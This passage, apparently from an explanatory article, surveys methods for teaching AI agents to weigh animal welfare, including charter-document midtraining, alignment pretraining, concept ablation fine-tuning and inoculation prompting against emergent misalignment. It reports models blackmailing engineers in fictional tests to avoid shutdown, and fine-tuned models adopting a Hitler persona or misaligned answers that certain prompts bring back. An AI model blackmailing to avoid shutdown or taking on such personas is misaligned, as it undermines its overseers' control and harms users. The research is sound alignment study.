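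The later training method also mattered. In another model, the charter documents made a 34-point difference after fine-tuning on examples, but only an 8-point difference after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a simple invented setting, and AI companies may have better methods.

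The companies' results are mixed. Anthropic trained models on documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on 41 million tokens of documents took fewer harmful actions than models that were only fine-tuned, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000. Extra fine-tuning therefore need not cancel the effect of the documents when both teach the same values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's later examples, by contrast, did nothing to reinforce concern for animals.

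*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in Anthropic's models, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, training on situations very similar to the test made blackmail much rarer but did not improve behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have, did help more broadly, as did training on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Baines and colleagues describe a less encouraging result. The effects of alignment midtraining tended to disappear when OpenAI trained the models to reason, and realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

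*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data. After the usual assistant training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model gave misaligned responses 9% of the time, compared with 34% for an ordinary model. Surprisingly, a model pretrained instead with extra documents about badly behaved AI systems also did better than the ordinary one. Training on documents about a kind of behaviour may make it easier for later training to encourage or suppress that behaviour, however the documents present it.

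Documents may work partly by making a feature more available to the network. If so, documents about animals should help most when the later training also depends on how a model treats animals. Developers could use reinforcement learning for this later training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover, and say the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them.

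### Stating the consideration in the instructions

The easiest method is to change the model's instructions, which requires no training. When Brazilek and colleagues added a description of a company that cares about animals to the travel agents' instructions, harmless bookings rose most in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2, by 69 to 77 points. These models had been among the worst without the description. The two oldest models gained only 17 and 22 points, so the gain may partly measure how well a model follows instructions in general. The researchers also had another model search 3,120 transcripts for signs that the agents had recognised a test. It found none, but an agent could recognise a test without mentioning it in the transcript.

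An instruction makes the model give more weight to something it can already identify, without teaching it anything new about animals. The effect lasts only while the instruction is present. In the farm test, four bullet points about driving made some models run over many more animals, and Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a value so easy to override is a poor way to keep agents aligned. Whoever writes the instructions also has to think to mention animals. But anyone can add an instruction within minutes, including to a commercial model whose weights they cannot change.

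### Removing a rival concept

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), works on the feature that the designer does not want. A network often represents a concept as a direction in its activity, so that the activity points further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. During fine-tuning, engineers remove this part of the activity, and the network has to learn the task from something else. If h is the activity in one layer, written as a list of numbers, and d is the concept's direction, with a length of 1, the next layer receives:

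h′ = h − (h · d)d

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers remove the network's internal direction for warning signs while training it to avoid wet floors. Signs can no longer help the network reduce its errors, so it has to use the water itself, if it can detect water. An explanation penalty also discourages reliance on signs, but it requires the engineers to mark the signs in the input, whereas removing the direction requires them to find the concept inside the network.

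The method also works best if the unwanted direction is at right angles to the wanted one. Suppose water has the direction (1, 0), signs have the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a wet floor without a sign produces the activity (5, 0). The part that points towards signs is 5 × 0.6 = 3. Removing it leaves:

(5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

This has a length of 4, so the signal for water has lost a fifth of its strength. If the two directions were the same, the signal would disappear.

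Removing a concept is useful when the right answers in training already depend on the neglected feature but the model relies on a rival concept instead. It would do little for the travel agents, which chose bullfights because these best matched the user's request, and an agent that ignored the request would be useless.

### Naming an unwanted trait during training

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a way to limit this. Researchers put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards. The models then rarely showed the broader bad behaviour. The instruction can also be narrower, as in *Consistency Training Along the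 Transformer Stack* (2026), where one example tells the model that it writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful and harmless.

This probably works for much the same reason as blocking in animals. The instruction already makes insecure code likely, so training has less error to reduce by changing the model's general behavior.

The model still learns the unwanted behaviour, and other prompts can bring it back. In *Inoculation Prompting*, "You are evil" did so easily, and even "You write secure code" had some effect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning led models to identify as Adolf Hitler and to give misaligned answers to 11% of questions. One inoculating instruction lowered the rate of misaligned answers to 6%, and another lowered it to 2%. Models trained with the second instruction never identified as Hitler by default, but they did so 90% of the time when the researchers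 restored the instruction. Some other prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13%, above the original level.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the behaviour returned most strongly under prompts that produced internal activity similar to that produced by the inoculating instruction. This similarity predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back better than similarity of wording did.

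*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) combined the method with midtraining by using an invented word in the inoculating instructions. Prompts containing this word also brought back bad behaviour, often even when they negated the instruction. The model responded more to the word than to the sentence's meaning, so the method had created a new shortcut.

A travel company would still need instructions, documents, examples or rewards that favour the bull, because neither inoculation nor concept ablation by itself teaches a model to consider animals. The two methods might then help control what the model learns from that material. For example, if the model started to avoid only the activities that people often call cruel, engineers could try removing the concept of public criticism during training, so that the model had to learn from what happens to the animal.
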